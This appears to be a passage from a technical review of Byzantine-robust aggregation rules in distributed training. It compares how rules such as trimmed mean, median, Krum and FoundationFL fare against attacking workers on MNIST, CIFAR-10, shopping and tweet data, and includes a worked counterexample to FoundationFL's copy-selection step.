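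In this study, therefore, whether a rule was adaptive did not fully determine whether it worked. The comparison between the Huber and truncated-quadratic rules also does not isolate the benefit of adapting, because both rules have the same formula for the radius in theory. In practice, the truncated-quadratic rule estimates its radius from medians of the received values, and on MNIST this worked about as well as using the true average and variance of the honest workers' values.

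Wang and colleagues attribute the Huber rule's failures to a bias that grows with the number of attackers. Their results on CIFAR-10 support this only in part. They used 25 workers and ResNet-20, with 40% of the data sorted by class. Under sign flipping, the Huber rule's accuracy fell from 66.9% with two attackers to 63.6% with three and 59.8% with four. Under inner product manipulation, it rose from 11.3% to 35.8% and then 42.2%, which the bias alone doesn't explain. Each hostile vector became shorter as attackers were added, but that should make no difference to a rule that clips them all to the same length.

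The MNIST tests also confirmed a prediction about bucketing. With 20 workers, all the rules could withstand at least six attackers on their own, but after bucketing they failed with more than four. Averaging workers in groups of two would produce this result, since five attackers can spoil five of the ten averages. Rules combined with nearest-neighbour mixing remained accurate with as many as nine attackers, but they failed when more than 80% of the data was sorted by digit and 30% of the workers were attackers.

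### Adding copies to an old rule

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) use a larger set of datasets in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* They argue that the server can make the trimmed mean and the median safe by adding vectors of its own. In their method, FoundationFL, the server forms two extreme vectors, one from the largest value in each coordinate and one from the smallest. It picks the worker's vector whose distance to the nearer extreme is greatest, adds n/2 copies of it to the n received vectors, and applies the trimmed mean or the median to all of them.

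The tests cover six datasets, including phone sensor data and shopping records, with 20 to 100 workers, 20% of them attackers. MNIST had 100 workers and the shopping data had 40. The Trim attack targets the trimmed mean and the median, and the Min-Max attack keeps every hostile vector within the range of distances found among honest workers. The next table gives error rates, so lower is better.

| Rule | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, Trim attack | Shopping data, no attack | Shopping data, Min-Max attack |
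|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 5% | 32% | 17% | 34% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 27% | 21% | 40% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 5% | 23% | 23% | 49% |
| Trimmed mean with copies | 5% | 5% | 17% | 21% |

On the shopping data, the trimmed mean and the median did worse than the plain average both with and without the attack. A rule with a good worst-case guarantee is therefore not necessarily the best choice against a particular attack. The added copies removed most of the damage.

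However, these attacks did not target the step that chooses which vector to copy. Suppose 80 honest workers all send 0, 19 attackers send 1, and one attacker sends 2. The extremes are 0 and 2, so the value farthest from both is 1, and the server adds 50 copies of it. The trimmed mean then discards 20 values at each end, as in the tests, and averages the remaining 60 zeros and 50 ones. It returns about 0.45, but would have returned 0 without the copies.

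If the attackers send values a million times larger, the error also becomes a million times larger. The trimmed mean with copies therefore has no finite robustness coefficient at this attacker fraction, despite its excellent results in the experiments. The median with copies still returns 0 here because 80 of the 150 values are honest, but it would fail with 26 attackers instead of 20. Fang and colleagues prove that training converges, but their proof assumes that the server computes the extra vectors from its own clean data, and the server does not do this in the method they tested.

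### Text and larger networks

Most of these tests used images, but Xu and colleagues also included text. Twenty workers, eight of them attackers, trained a Transformer to classify tweets from the Sentiment140 dataset as positive or negative. Transformers are the type of network behind large language models, but this one had only two layers and was trained for 6,000 steps.

The method applies Nesterov momentum, which reuses earlier steps, at the server after robust aggregation. When the workers' data came from the same source, it reached 80.2% accuracy without attacks, 79.5% when attackers sent the honest average reversed and ten times as long, and 76.9% when they reversed it without changing its length. The best alternatives reached around 73%.

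The method used Krum throughout, so these figures measure the benefit of momentum, not of an aggregation rule. Krum adapts to the spread among honest workers, so the test shows that an adaptive rule can work on text, but not whether a fixed threshold would have done worse.

Xu and colleagues also used more workers than the other studies. On MNIST they trained with 500 workers, up to 200 of them attackers. On CIFAR-10 they used 40 workers to train ResNet-18, a network with fewer than 12 million parameters that Fang and colleagues also trained. When 30% of the workers were attackers that sent the reversed honest average, their method, which uses a non-standard kind of momentum at the server, reached 52% accuracy in about 2,300 steps. Ordinary momentum at the workers again helped, but took 3,600 steps. Plain gradient descent and the two methods with ordinary momentum at the server did not reach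 52% within 6,000 steps.

None of the experiments described here used a large language model or thousands of workers. Models with billions of parameters could behave differently because they can fit more of their data and because small errors in each coordinate can add up to a large total error.

### The missing measurement

None of the studies described here reports a direct test of whether adapting helps. Such a test would have to record the spread among honest workers and the aggregation error throughout training, for both an adaptive rule and one with a fixed threshold. Final accuracy is not a substitute, because it also depends on the step size, the difficulty of the task and how well the rule handles workers with unusual data.

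Two measurements by Karimireddy and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They found a smaller B² in wider networks, which supports the idea that honest gradients can come to agree, but that experiment did not compare adaptive and fixed rules. They also measured the error of single aggregation steps on random vectors, with attackers copying one honest worker. For several attacker fractions and spreads, Krum and both medians had larger errors than the plain average. Aggregation error is the right quantity to measure, but this test involved no training and used an attack against which averaging is hard to beat.
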